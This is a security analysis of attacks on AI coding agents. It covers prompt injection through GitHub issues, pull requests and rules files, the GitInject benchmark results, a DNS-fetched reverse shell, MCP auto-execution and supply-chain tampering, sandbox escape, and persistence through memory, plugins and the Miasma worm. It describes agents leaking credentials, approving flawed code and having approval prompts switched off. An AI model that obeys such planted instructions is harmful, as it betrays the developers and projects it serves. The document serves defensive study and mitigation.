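Aonan Guan published Comment and Control on 15 April 2026, after testing the Gemini and Copilot agents with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. The name refers to the attack taking place entirely on GitHub. The instructions arrive in a title or comment, and the stolen data leaves in another comment or a pull request, so an attacker needs no server of their own. SecurityWeek notes that the Claude agent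 could present stolen credentials as a security finding.

ATLAS entries T0051.002, T0053 and T0086 together describe the Claude attack better than Command and Control (T0108), which is a poor match because the attacker doesn't keep control of the agent after the theft. The Copilot attack is only partly automatic, since a person has to assign the issue. That person sees an innocent request because the instructions are in a hidden comment. Guan reports that Copilot's additional runtime protections did not prevent the theft.

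Anthropic said its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", so the people who install it must provide much of the protection. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* rates the overall impact as medium and reports no known real-world exploitation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 9.4 rating for the Claude tool, because how much an attacker gains depends on whether a project gives secrets to jobs that outsiders can start. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to jobs started by pull requests from forks.

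*GitLost*, an account by Levi that the security company Noma published on 6 July, describes an attack that sought private text instead of credentials. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets a team describe an automated job in ordinary language and have Claude or Copilot carry it out. The workflow in the attack started when an issue was assigned, and its agent could post comments and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned it, the agent fetched the README from a private repository and posted it publicly. GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this, but rewording bypassed them.

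The GitLost leak resembles the one through GitHub's MCP server, except that nobody had asked the agent to look at the issue, so advising users on what to ask their agents would not have helped.

The third disclosure came from Elad Meged of Novee Security, who reported his findings in late July and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference on 5 August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested the vendors' own repositories with their default settings. According to Security Arsenal (2026), a single issue from an account without privileges let an attacker run code on Anthropic's and Google's runners and take over the next scheduled agent run at OpenAI.

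The Claude Code flaw with a published number, CVE-2026-54316, gave attackers a way to get data out. The harness allowed the agent to fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without asking. Anyone can create a repository on the site, so an attacker could receive stolen data there. Accounts of the Gemini flaw differ. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* links the 10.0 rating to access to credentials in another process. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes CVE-2026-12537 as allowing a settings file to run commands before the sandbox started. If the second account is right, a better-trained model would not have fixed the problem.

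The Codex finding is an example of the gap in ATLAS noted earlier, the handover from one agent to another. OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues used more than one agent run. An attacker could use the first run to leave a file with instructions that the next run would follow.

None of these disclosures is based on a criminal attack. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three vendors Novee tested have released mitigations. However, updating the product doesn't change the permissions in a project's own workflow file, and SC Media says Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

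### GitInject

Disclosures like these show that an attack can work, but not which products or settings make it likely to succeed. GitInject, a test framework that Isbarov and colleagues first published in June 2026, makes it easier to compare them. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack as an issue or pull request, and lets GitHub run the job. It then checks the result, for example whether a token has appeared in a comment. To decide whether a reviewer had missed a flaw, the researchers used a language model and checked its verdict.

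The researchers compared real jobs on GitHub with three simulators in 69 test cases, 14 of which succeeded on GitHub. The simulator AgentDojo missed ten of those 14 and the other two missed all of them, because none of the simulators reproduced the files and credentials on a real runner. Live tests can also expose false alarms. One attack, on an agent that repairs failed builds, worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but when the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the job.

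The study covers eleven attacks on workflows for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. Not every attack applies to every workflow, which left 23 combinations, and 15 of them succeeded with at least one of the models tested:

- Stealing credentials: 5 of 10.
- Making the reviewer approve or overlook a flaw: 5 of 6.
- Listing private repositories: 1 of 3.
- Running up the project's bill: 4 of 4.

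In the billing attack, a very long pull request cost the project about $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker would need a great many of them to do much financial damage.

Where the attacker put the instructions mattered more. Some attacks put them in the text of an issue or pull request, while others added a rules file to the proposed change. When the job fetched the proposed version of the project, the harness loaded that file as if it came from the maintainers. A stranger could therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing their contribution before anyone had accepted it.

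The table leaves out the billing attack and the tests of Cline. GPT's total is lower because fewer of the text-based attacks applied to the Codex workflow.

| Model | Attacks that worked through issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked through a rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
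| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the pull request text, but only two resisted the rules files. In one test, a pull request added a flawed security module and a rules file that excluded that kind of flaw from the review. Claude approved the code, although it had reported the flaw when there was no rules file. All 20 reworded rules-file attacks still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all 20 reworded pull request texts still failed.

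Two of the rules-file attacks also worked every time when the researchers tried them on GitLab and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, the agent also disclosed its token in response to ordinary pull request text, so an agent that resists such text on GitHub may not resist it on another platform.

Claude resisted instructions in issue text in GitInject's tests, but Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time in Khan's. The two used different models and workflows, and also different requests. In GitInject the attacker asked for a token or a list of private repositories, whereas in Khan's test the request was to install a package, which looks like routine preparation. IssueTrojanBench found the same pattern, with package installation the most successful of its four unsafe actions. A good result in GitInject's issue tests is therefore weak evidence that a triage agent would have withstood the attack on Cline.

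The researchers also changed the workflows' settings and repeated the nine attacks that used pull requests, along with five ordinary review tasks.

| Setting | Attacks that worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 9 | 5 |
| Don't store the job's token with the project files | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
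| Combine the token, tool and Markdown settings | 2 | 4 |
| Let only trusted authors start the agent | 0 | 4 |
| Combine the token, tool, Markdown and author settings | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

GitHub's standard step for fetching a project stores the job's token among the project files unless the maintainers turn this off. Turning it off takes one line and had no downside in the tests. Removing Markdown files worked because the rules files were in that format, but agents can also load settings from other kinds of file. Filtering by author stopped every attack because the attacks came from outsiders, whose submissions no longer received automatic reviews. Preventing the agent from merging changes did not protect against misleading reviews, which a maintainer might still trust.

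Each attack was run only five times, so one that failed in all five could still have a success rate of up to 43%. Isbarov and colleagues changed the trigger in Google's workflow to one that gives secrets to pull requests from forks, an option that Google documents with a warning. They kept the default trigger for Claude and Codex but do not explain how those agents received their API keys when the pull request came from a fork, so it is unclear whether a stranger could repeat the Claude and Codex results on a project that uses GitHub's default protection.

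## Execution: from injected text to commands on a machine

Hostile code can run in several ways when a developer opens a project with a coding assistant. In prompt injection, the model reads planted text and asks to run a command. The editor or harness may also start a program named in the project's settings before the model receives any input, or an attacker may have altered the assistant before the developer installed it. These cases need different fixes, only some of which involve the model.

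| Path | What starts the command | Main entries | Can model training help? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows planted text | The harness, at the model's request | ATLAS T0051.001, then T0053 | Partly | Mozilla 0DIN's demonstration, June 2026 |
| The project's settings name a program | The harness or editor, without the model | ATT&CK T1204.002 (User Execution: Malicious File) | No | Amazon Q flaw CVE-2026-12957 |
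| An intruder alters the assistant | The altered assistant | ATT&CK T1195.002, then ATLAS T0103 (Deploy AI Agent) | Only if the intruder's code uses the model | Amazon Q extension, July 2025 |

On every path, the command falls under ATT&CK's Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059). ATLAS has its own version of that entry, T0050, so a team that uses only ATLAS numbers can still record that a command ran.

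### What the harness checks

Planted text (T0051) can affect the machine only if the harness carries out a tool call (T0053). Before doing so, a typical harness works through several checks, though the details differ between products:

- Whether the tool exists and its inputs have the right form.
- Whether the user's settings allow the call, forbid it or require approval.
- For a file, whether it is inside the project folder.
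- For a command, whether its text matches a list of permitted or forbidden commands.
- Whether the call should run in a sandbox or directly on the machine.

If the settings require approval, the harness shows the command to the developer, who then has much the same information as the harness.

These checks can miss a harmful action even when it is in the call itself. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) acknowledged that two of the company's assistants could run some commands on a malicious file without asking the user.

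A more basic limit is that the checks cover only the call as the model wrote it. Many ordinary commands name a script or package without showing its contents. A command that starts a project's setup script looks the same whether the script creates a folder or opens a connection to an attacker. Reading the script helps, unless it downloads further instructions from elsewhere.

### The 0DIN demonstration

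0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, published an attack of this kind on 25 June 2026. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether an attacker who controlled only a public repository could run code on the machine of anyone who opened the repository with Claude Code.

Their repository contained a Python package with ordinary setup notes. The package would not work until the user initialised it, and its error message gave the command to do that. The command started a script that looked up a configuration value in the attacker's DNS records and ran whatever came back. DNS is the internet's directory of names and addresses, and its records can also hold short text.

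The developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent read the notes, installed the required packages, tried the program and got the error. It then ran the command from the error message, as many developers would have done. The script fetched the attacker's text, which opened a reverse shell (T0072 in ATLAS), a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker type commands there. The developer's terminal showed two lines of normal setup messages, while the attacker had the developer's access to the machine, including any keys and tokens in the environment.

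The agent had a good reason to run the command, and nothing in the command's text was suspicious. The harmful part was in a DNS record that the attacker could change at any time without touching the repository. A scanner that followed the script to the record would have retrieved only what the record contained at that moment.

Hall and Engelbrecht also claim that every file in the repository would pass review, which is too strong. The script contained a line that ran text from the internet as a command. A careful reviewer, or an agent that read the script before running it, could object to that line without knowing what the record held.

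They call the attack indirect prompt injection, but the term fits only loosely. The setup notes were not written to divert a model from its task, and a developer who followed them by hand would have got the same reverse shell. MITRE's definition of T0051 requires the model to act in unintended ways, whereas the developer in this case did want the agent to set up the project. T0053, T0050 and T0072 clearly apply, and T0051.001 is debatable. The distinction matters for training because teaching a model to disregard a stranger's instructions does little when following them is a normal part of the job. Teaching it to inspect scripts before running them might help.

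The account gives no model version, permission settings or success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. AIShellJack's success rates of 41% to 84% can't be used as an estimate because they came from instructions planted in rules files.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will actually run, including the contents of any script and anything the script fetches. The harness can show a script by opening the file named in the command. Showing what the script fetches is much harder, because the harness would have to fetch the text itself, and the attacker's server could return something different a moment later. Running only the copy the developer approved would solve this for a simple download, but a script can fetch things in many ways. Some of the protection therefore has to come from limiting what the command can do while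 it runs.

### Edits that the editor acts on

An agent can also cause code to run without requesting a terminal command. Many products let an agent edit project files freely because the developer can review the changes later. But editors normally read some of those files and act on them, so after the harness checks the edit, the editor may start a program or contact a server.

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for attacks that combine prompt injection with legitimate editor features, and named his findings IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing software. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had disclosed more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had received CVE numbers (identifiers in a public catalogue of software flaws). The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro,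 GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks stole data or ran the attacker's code on the machine.

The findings were less varied than the total may suggest. Marzouk said the most surprising finding was that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". A few patterns therefore recurred across many products, probably because they are built on similar editors and give their agents similar tools. A vendor that fixes one reported flaw may still be open to the same pattern through another editor feature. The total counts a researcher's findings, not criminal attacks.

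RoguePilot worked in much the same way. Copilot created a file, and the editor then sent a token to an outside server. In ATLAS terms, such attacks begin with T0051.001 and T0053. If the agent edits its own settings, T0081 also applies, and the change may outlast the session.

MITRE widened T0053 on 31 July 2026 to cover an agent opening another installed application through a link instead of calling it as a tool. A harness that checks only terminal commands would not catch this.

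### Programs that start before the model reads anything

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that developers add to an editor as a plug-in. Like many assistants, it can use MCP servers, some of which are programs that the harness starts on the developer's machine. A settings file names each program and its options. This is reasonable when the user writes the file, but Amazon Q also read one from the project folder, where anyone who could get a change into the repository could have put it.

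According to *MCP Auto-Execution*, by the cloud security company Wiz, when a developer opened the project in VS Code and activated Amazon Q, the extension started the program named in the project's file. The program inherited the developer's environment, the set of values that a login session passes to the programs it starts, which often includes cloud credentials and other keys. In Wiz's test, the program queried AWS for the identity behind the active session and sent the result to an outside address. This proved that the program could use the developer's cloud credentials, although the test didn't steal a key. The Hacker News (2026) notes that further damage would depend on the developer's permissions and could extend to production systems.

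Training the model could not have prevented this, because the harness read the file and started the program without waiting for any output from the model. The attacker didn't have to write any text for the model. The fix had to be in the software that reads the settings, and Amazon Q now warns the developer about an untrusted MCP server and shows its command before starting it.

The warning relies on the developer to judge a command by its text, so it has the same weakness as other approval prompts when the command fetches something later. Wiz also recommends giving such programs only the parts of the environment they need. Neither Wiz nor AWS mentions such a change in Amazon Q, so a developer who accepts the warning may still hand over credentials.

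Wiz and AWS disagree about how much the victim had to do. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the user must first trust the workspace when prompted. Wiz says there was no prompt, and that no check prevented the program from running in an untrusted folder. They may disagree partly because they mean different prompts. VS Code can ask whether a developer trusts a whole folder, and The Hacker News says Wiz found that a separate prompt about the MCP servers was missing. A developer who trusts a folder so that the editor's features work has not knowingly agreed to run a particular program. But if AWS is right, a developer who opened the project in the editor's restricted mode would have been safe.

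The flaw was in Language Servers for AWS, a component that all four Amazon Q plug-ins include. Version 1.65.0 fixed it. AWS nevertheless recommends 1.69.0 or later, which also fixes CVE-2026-12958, a flaw in which a link inside a project could lead to files outside it. AWS gives these versions as the first with both fixes:

| Product | Affected by one or both flaws | First version with both fixes |
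|---|---|---|
| Language Servers for AWS | Before 1.69.0 | 1.69.0 |
| Amazon Q Developer for VS Code | Before 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Amazon Q Developer for JetBrains | Before 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Amazon Q Developer for Eclipse | Before 2.7.4 | 2.7.4 |
| AWS Toolkit with Amazon Q for Visual Studio | Before 1.94.0.0 | 1.94.0.0 |

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon released the fix on 12 May, about six weeks before the public disclosure. The component normally updates itself, so most users probably had the fix before the disclosure. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026) reproduces the flaw's public record, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of 23 June.

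Wiz lists flaws related to the one in Amazon Q in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, as well as one in VS Code itself from 2020 and one in an extension for npm from 2021. The Gemini CLI flaw in the previous section is similar, if PointGuard AI is right that a settings file could run commands before the sandbox started. Editors had this problem before they had agents, and agents have added more settings files that can start programs. Wiz points out that attackers already use fake job interviews to get developers to clone and run a "coding test", which would be an easy way to deliver such a file.

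ATLAS has no exact entry for this path. The closest is *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (T0011.002), but it describes a victim who invokes the tool while interacting with an agent, and here the program ran without any tool call. The revised text of AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) also excludes software that only uses a tool package to deliver ordinary malware. ATT&CK's Malicious File followed by T1059 is more accurate. Recording the case as prompt injection could lead investigators to look for planted text that never existed, when they should be checking the project's settings files.

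### When the attacker changes the assistant

The intruder who put a destructive prompt into Amazon Q's VS Code extension in July 2025 (AML.CS0047) began with the build pipeline. AWS (2025) explains that its build service, CodeBuild, could expose a repository's access token if it automatically built a pull request from an untrusted contributor, because the contributor's code could read the token from memory. The intruder got the token for the extension's repository this way. The token had more permissions than the build needed, and the intruder could use it to change the project's code.

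On 13 July the intruder committed code that had no effect during development and testing. According to Koi's *Amazon's AI Assistant Almost Nuked a Million Developers' Production Environments*, when Amazon built the release version, this code replaced one of the extension's source files with a different copy from GitHub that contained the destructive prompt. As in the 0DIN demonstration, the code a reviewer would have seen first only fetched the harmful part.

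The intruder had stored the prompt under a tag, a label for one version of a repository. mbgsec (2025), a security researcher's site, reports that the commit could still be read after somebody deleted the tag, because GitHub keeps old commits and a public archive had recorded their identifiers. Investigators of similar incidents should check deleted tags and branches as well as the current code.

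Amazon's release process automatically included the commit in version 1.84.0. When a developer started the extension, the added code was supposed to launch Amazon Q's command-line agent with approval prompts switched off and instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that a syntax error prevented the added code from changing any services or customer environments. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, specifies that the code did run when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the agent. The intruder had therefore achieved code execution on developers' machines, although the destructive step never happened. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.1 out of 10 on the newer version of the CVSS scale.

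AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It told users to remove every copy of 1.84.0 and any versions others had built from it.

The extension had nearly one million installs, according to Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*. That figure counts all installs of the extension, not the people who received the altered version, so the headline on Koi's article exaggerates how close the incident came to disaster. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* also judged the risk of wiping to be low. The intruder told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". The release process would have distributed a working payload just as readily, whatever the motive.

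PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code*, a copy of MITRE's case study, divides the attack into seven steps. It describes one step as the extension deploying an agent with the malicious prompt, but given the syntax error, this is best read as what the code was meant to do. The matching ATLAS technique is Deploy AI Agent (T0103), in which an attacker launches an agent on the victim's system and sets its goals and permissions. The case study classifies the prompt as direct injection because the intruder's code gave it to the agent in the user's place.

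By July 2026, MITRE had labelled Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) "realized". If MITRE based that label on the Amazon Q incident, the label refers to an attempt that destroyed nothing.

A model that refused to delete a user's files could have stopped this particular prompt. But someone who can change an extension can add any code, including ordinary malware that doesn't need an agent. The intruder in the Cline incident also used a stolen token to add code to a release, and that code did run. In both cases, the more important protections were tokens with narrow permissions and control over what went into a release. AWS added protection against reading tokens from memory, but it still advises projects not to automatically build pull requests from untrusted contributors, since their code can access whatever the build can access.

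### What a sandbox changes

An attacker who takes control of a local agent gains the agent's access to the machine, which ATLAS covers in *Local AI Agent* (T0112.000). A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whatever the command fetches later, so it helps where the permission check is weak. It doesn't prevent the model from following planted text or a permitted command from running. In the 0DIN case, a sandbox without the developer's keys would have left the attacker little to steal, and one that blocked unknown network connections would have prevented the reverse shell.

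MITRE includes sandboxing in the mitigation Segmentation of AI Agent Components (M0032). It advises limiting resources and network access, and building a fresh environment from a clean image before each run. A fresh environment removes anything an attacker left in the old one, but not changes the agent has already saved to the project.

Network limits can get in the way of ordinary work, because a coding agent often has to download packages. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* lists four settings that OpenAI's cloud version of Codex offered in 2025: no internet access (the default), full access, a list of domains chosen by the user, and a ready-made list for common dependencies. With full access, text in a GitHub issue could take over the agent and make it send code or secrets to an outside server. With access off, the same text could still lead the agent to write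 harmful code, but that code would run only after somebody had merged it. A list of permitted domains protects the agent only if the sites on it are safe, as Novee's finding about Claude Code and Hugging Face showed.

The sandbox also has to cover the program that the attacker uses. Many sandboxes contain only the commands that the agent runs in its terminal. Such a sandbox would not have contained the program that Amazon Q started from a project's settings, or the code added to the extension. To contain either, a developer would have to run the whole editor, with its extensions, in a container or virtual machine that held no valuable credentials. A team comparing products should ask which processes run inside each sandbox.

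### What Escape to Host covers

ATLAS covers breaking out of a sandbox under Escape to Host (T0105), which corresponds to T1611 in ATT&CK. MITRE defines it as leaving a container or virtualised environment to reach the machine underneath, and labels it "demonstrated".

The entry covers two different events. In the first, the attacker finds a flaw in the sandbox. In June, PentesterLab (2026) described an example in which a malicious repository could run code outside Claude Code's sandbox. In the second, the sandbox works as designed, but the attacker changes the agent's configuration so that the harness no longer uses it. MITRE gives this as its example for AI systems. Updating the sandbox can fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires settings that the agent cannot change.

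T0105 doesn't apply when the command was never in a sandbox, as in the 0DIN demonstration and both Amazon Q cases. It also doesn't apply when data leaves through a connection the sandbox allows, which is exfiltration. Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (T0097) sounds similar but mainly covers malware that hides its behaviour when it detects an analysis environment.

The two kinds of escape also leave different traces. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) tells defenders to look for containers with unusual privileges or access to the host's folders, followed by new processes on the host. Those signs may be missing if the attacker has only changed a setting, because the harness then starts the command on the host in the normal way. A team has to monitor the agent's configuration file to notice the changed setting.

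## Persistence: how an injection outlasts the session

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, because using it doesn't change its weights. If an instruction that an agent read on Monday still affects it on Friday, it was stored outside the model, and the harness or another program must have loaded it again. Investigators can therefore look for persistence in files, saved conversations and connected services.

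Suppose an agent reads an issue containing an attacker's instruction, saves the instruction in its memory, adds it to the project's rules file and commits the change. A colleague then clones the project. Deleting the issue still leaves the instruction in the agent's memory, the project's rules file and the colleague's clone.

The table lists the main stores. Its last column refers to Miasma, a worm that spread through GitHub in June 2026.

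| Store | What remains after someone deletes the original issue or file | What removes the copy | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation thread (T0080.001) | The text in the conversation's history | Starting a new conversation | "Demonstrated" in ATLAS, July 2026 |
| Memory (T0080.000) | The note the agent saved | Deleting the note and any later notes based on it | "Demonstrated" in ATLAS, July 2026 |
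| Project settings and rules files (T0081) | The changed file | Restoring a clean version on every branch | Real attack (Miasma) |
| The developer's own settings (T0081) | The changed file in the home directory | Removing the added entry and the program it starts | Real attacks (Miasma and a related worm) |
| Tools, plugins and skills (T0110) | The altered tool | Disconnecting or uninstalling it, or installing a checked version | Real attacks with skills and an MCP server, a demonstration with plugins |
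| Clones, branches and forks | Every other copy of the project | Cleaning or deleting each copy | Real attack (Miasma) |

Temporary files can also carry an instruction from one session to the next. eSecurity Planet describes a case of this between Codex runs as persistent agent hijacking. The next section covers backdoors in a product's own code.

### Conversation threads and memory

An injected instruction in a conversation thread lasts as long as the thread. Closing the program may not remove it, because many products let the user resume an old conversation. It affects everyone who shares the thread. A new conversation starts clean unless the user carries over a summary of the old one.

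Memory lasts longer because notes stay until somebody deletes them or the product discards them. Depending on the product, the model saves these notes through a tool or the harness saves them automatically. A poisoned note usually affects only one user, but it can affect that user's work on unrelated projects if the product keeps a single memory for all of them.

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* mentions that an attacker can get a model to save preferences as well as instructions. A false preference may be harder to spot than an instruction. If a note records that the team likes to download packages from a certain site, the developer may assume a colleague said so. A search for suspicious commands would miss this note, so anyone cleaning up has to read the notes and ask where each one came from. They should also check notes from later sessions, since the model may have repeated the false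 preference in its own words.

### Settings and rules files

Many coding agents read settings and rules from two sets of files. One is in the project and reaches everyone who has a copy of the project. The other is in the developer's home directory and applies to every project on that machine. The harness normally loads both when a session starts, so a change to either one carries into later sessions until someone reverses it.

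An agent can make such a change if its permissions let it edit these files, as agents often did in IssueTrojanBench. An intruder with a stolen token, or malware on the developer's machine, can make the same change without using a model.

MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* technique also covers switching off approval prompts. A responder could delete all the planted text and still leave the agent running without those prompts. Comparing the agent's settings with a known good copy would reveal the change.

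Some settings also start programs. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and three package managers among the tools whose configuration files can contain a command. Some tools run the command when the developer installs dependencies or runs tests, and others when the developer opens a folder or starts an agent session. SafeDep, which sells protection against malicious packages, says that in most cases the tool asks the developer once to trust the project before running the command. A developer who agreed months ago may get no new warning when somebody adds a command.

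### Poisoned tools and skills

MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes an attacker who alters a harmless tool already in the agent's environment, either a built-in tool or one the agent reaches through MCP. The altered tool takes effect whenever the harness loads its description or the agent calls it. If the tool runs on a shared server, one change reaches every user of that server.

ATLAS case study AML.CS0054 shows how a tool's description can control an agent. Invariant Labs hosted a remote MCP tool whose description hid an instruction for the agent to find and read the user's credential files and put their contents into one of the tool's inputs. When the user called the tool, the credentials went to the researchers' server along with the rest of the input. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool* classifies the case as an exercise.

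None of the nine steps in the case study falls under Persistence. The tool was malicious from the start, whereas MITRE describes T0110 in terms of harmless tools that an attacker later alters. The case still shows why a poisoned tool can last. The tool's description is stored on the server, and the harness fetches it again when the agent reconnects, so cleaning the developer's machine doesn't remove it. The user has to disconnect the server and replace any credentials it received. Reading the tool's description before connecting helps only until the server's operator changes it, unless the harness reports changes.

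Skills usually sit on the developer's own machine, so uninstalling one removes its instructions but not anything the agent installed while following them. In a real campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers put large numbers of malicious skills on a marketplace. The skills' instructions led agents to download and run software for stealing passwords and keys. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) also describes an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. That is about 0.16%, far below the share with critical problems in Snyk's scan, which also counted faults such as exposed secrets.

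### Plugin4Shell

A plugin is a package that can add skills, commands, MCP server connections and other components to an agent at once. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs with the user's full permissions and without a sandbox. A skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

Plugins also change after people install them. Red Hat describes updates without any verification, in which a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. One malicious commit therefore reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Some marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plugin to the version they reviewed. They record that version's Git commit identifier, which is calculated from the commit's contents, and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

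In May 2026, the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the pin still looked intact, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

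Constantin (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell* that the attack needs no click from the user, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved the pin to a newer version, the agent fetched the plugin again and could receive the attacker's code. The user only needed to have installed the plugin earlier, and might have chosen it carefully.

The fix belongs in the agent, which must compare the code it received with the pin. The four vendors responded differently:

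- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0.
- Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR's findings became public in September.
- Google retired Gemini CLI without fixing it and, as ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports, directed users to its successor, Antigravity.

GitHub responded that it already rejects the misleading names the attack on Copilot relies on. The researchers answered that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts, some of which accept such names. A Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub is therefore much less exposed than the headlines suggest.

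AIR had working exploits against all four agents, so Plugin4Shell counts as a demonstration. The company also calls the whole attack "proven end to end", citing two of its own earlier studies. In one, a plugin that AIR built reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. In the other, AIR counted 925 skills that had been taken from their original maintainers and were used by 134,000 agents. These results suggest that an attacker could get control of a popular plugin or skill, but they don't show that anyone has combined such a takeover with the pinning flaw.

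Updating the agent fixes the flaw. A team that suspects an earlier swap should also compare its installed plugins with the reviewed versions, and check the agent's settings and memory for changes a swapped plugin may have made. T0110 fits a plugin whose new code alters the agent's tools. If the new code is ordinary malware, ATT&CK's Compromise Software Supply Chain (T1195.002) is more accurate.

### The Miasma worm

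Miasma is a worm, so it spreads from one victim to the next by itself. It steals credentials from a developer's machine, including GitHub tokens. If a token gives write access to repositories, the worm uses it to add files to them. Some of these files are settings for coding agents and editors, and they start the worm again on the machine of the next person who opens the project.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examined a commit from early June that added the malware to a popular project along with five ways to start it:

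- Settings files for Claude Code and for Gemini CLI ran it at the start of a session.
- A VS Code settings file ran it when the developer opened the folder.
- A changed test script ran it when someone tested the project.
- A rules file for Cursor asked the agent to run it as part of the project's setup.

Only the Cursor file is prompt injection, so a model that didn't follow it would have blocked only one of the five triggers. The other four don't depend on what the model does. Most of these tools first prompt the user to decide whether to trust the project, as SafeDep explains elsewhere, so its claim that the malware runs with no further interaction needs qualifying.

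The Miasma worm wrote to five repositories belonging to the same maintainer within 49 seconds. SafeDep searched GitHub and found 123 repositories with the planted Claude and Gemini settings. The true number was probably higher, since the search covers only the main branches of indexed projects. SafeDep thinks the attacker used a stolen token but could not confirm how the first intrusion happened. Miasma is therefore evidence that attackers use agent settings to persist and spread, but not that text in an issue started the outbreak.

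Miasma also writes to the developer's home directory. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) reports that Miasma and a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, find the settings of AI coding tools there and add an entry that runs the malware at every session. The worms leave existing entries alone, so the assistant seems to work normally. If a tool relies on a rules file, they add an instruction for the model to that file. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* counted 13 targeted tools in the worm's source code, which its authors had released in June. The code shows what the worm can attempt but not how many machines it infected through each tool. Since anyone can now adapt the code, later versions may also target other tools.

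In July 2026 ATLAS still labelled T0081 "demonstrated", although Miasma had changed agents' settings in a real attack the month before. The label was probably out of date. The Cursor file also shows that attackers have put prompt injection into repository files, but SafeDep did not establish whether any agent followed the injected instructions.

#### What happened at Microsoft

On 5 June somebody used a contributor's account to push a malicious commit to durabletask, a Microsoft project on GitHub. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the commit added the malware and four files to start it, without changing any source code. The commit message described a code change, so a reviewer could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the message with the changed files. Attackers had used the same account in May, when they published malicious versions of the project's Python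 package. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials stolen in that attack.

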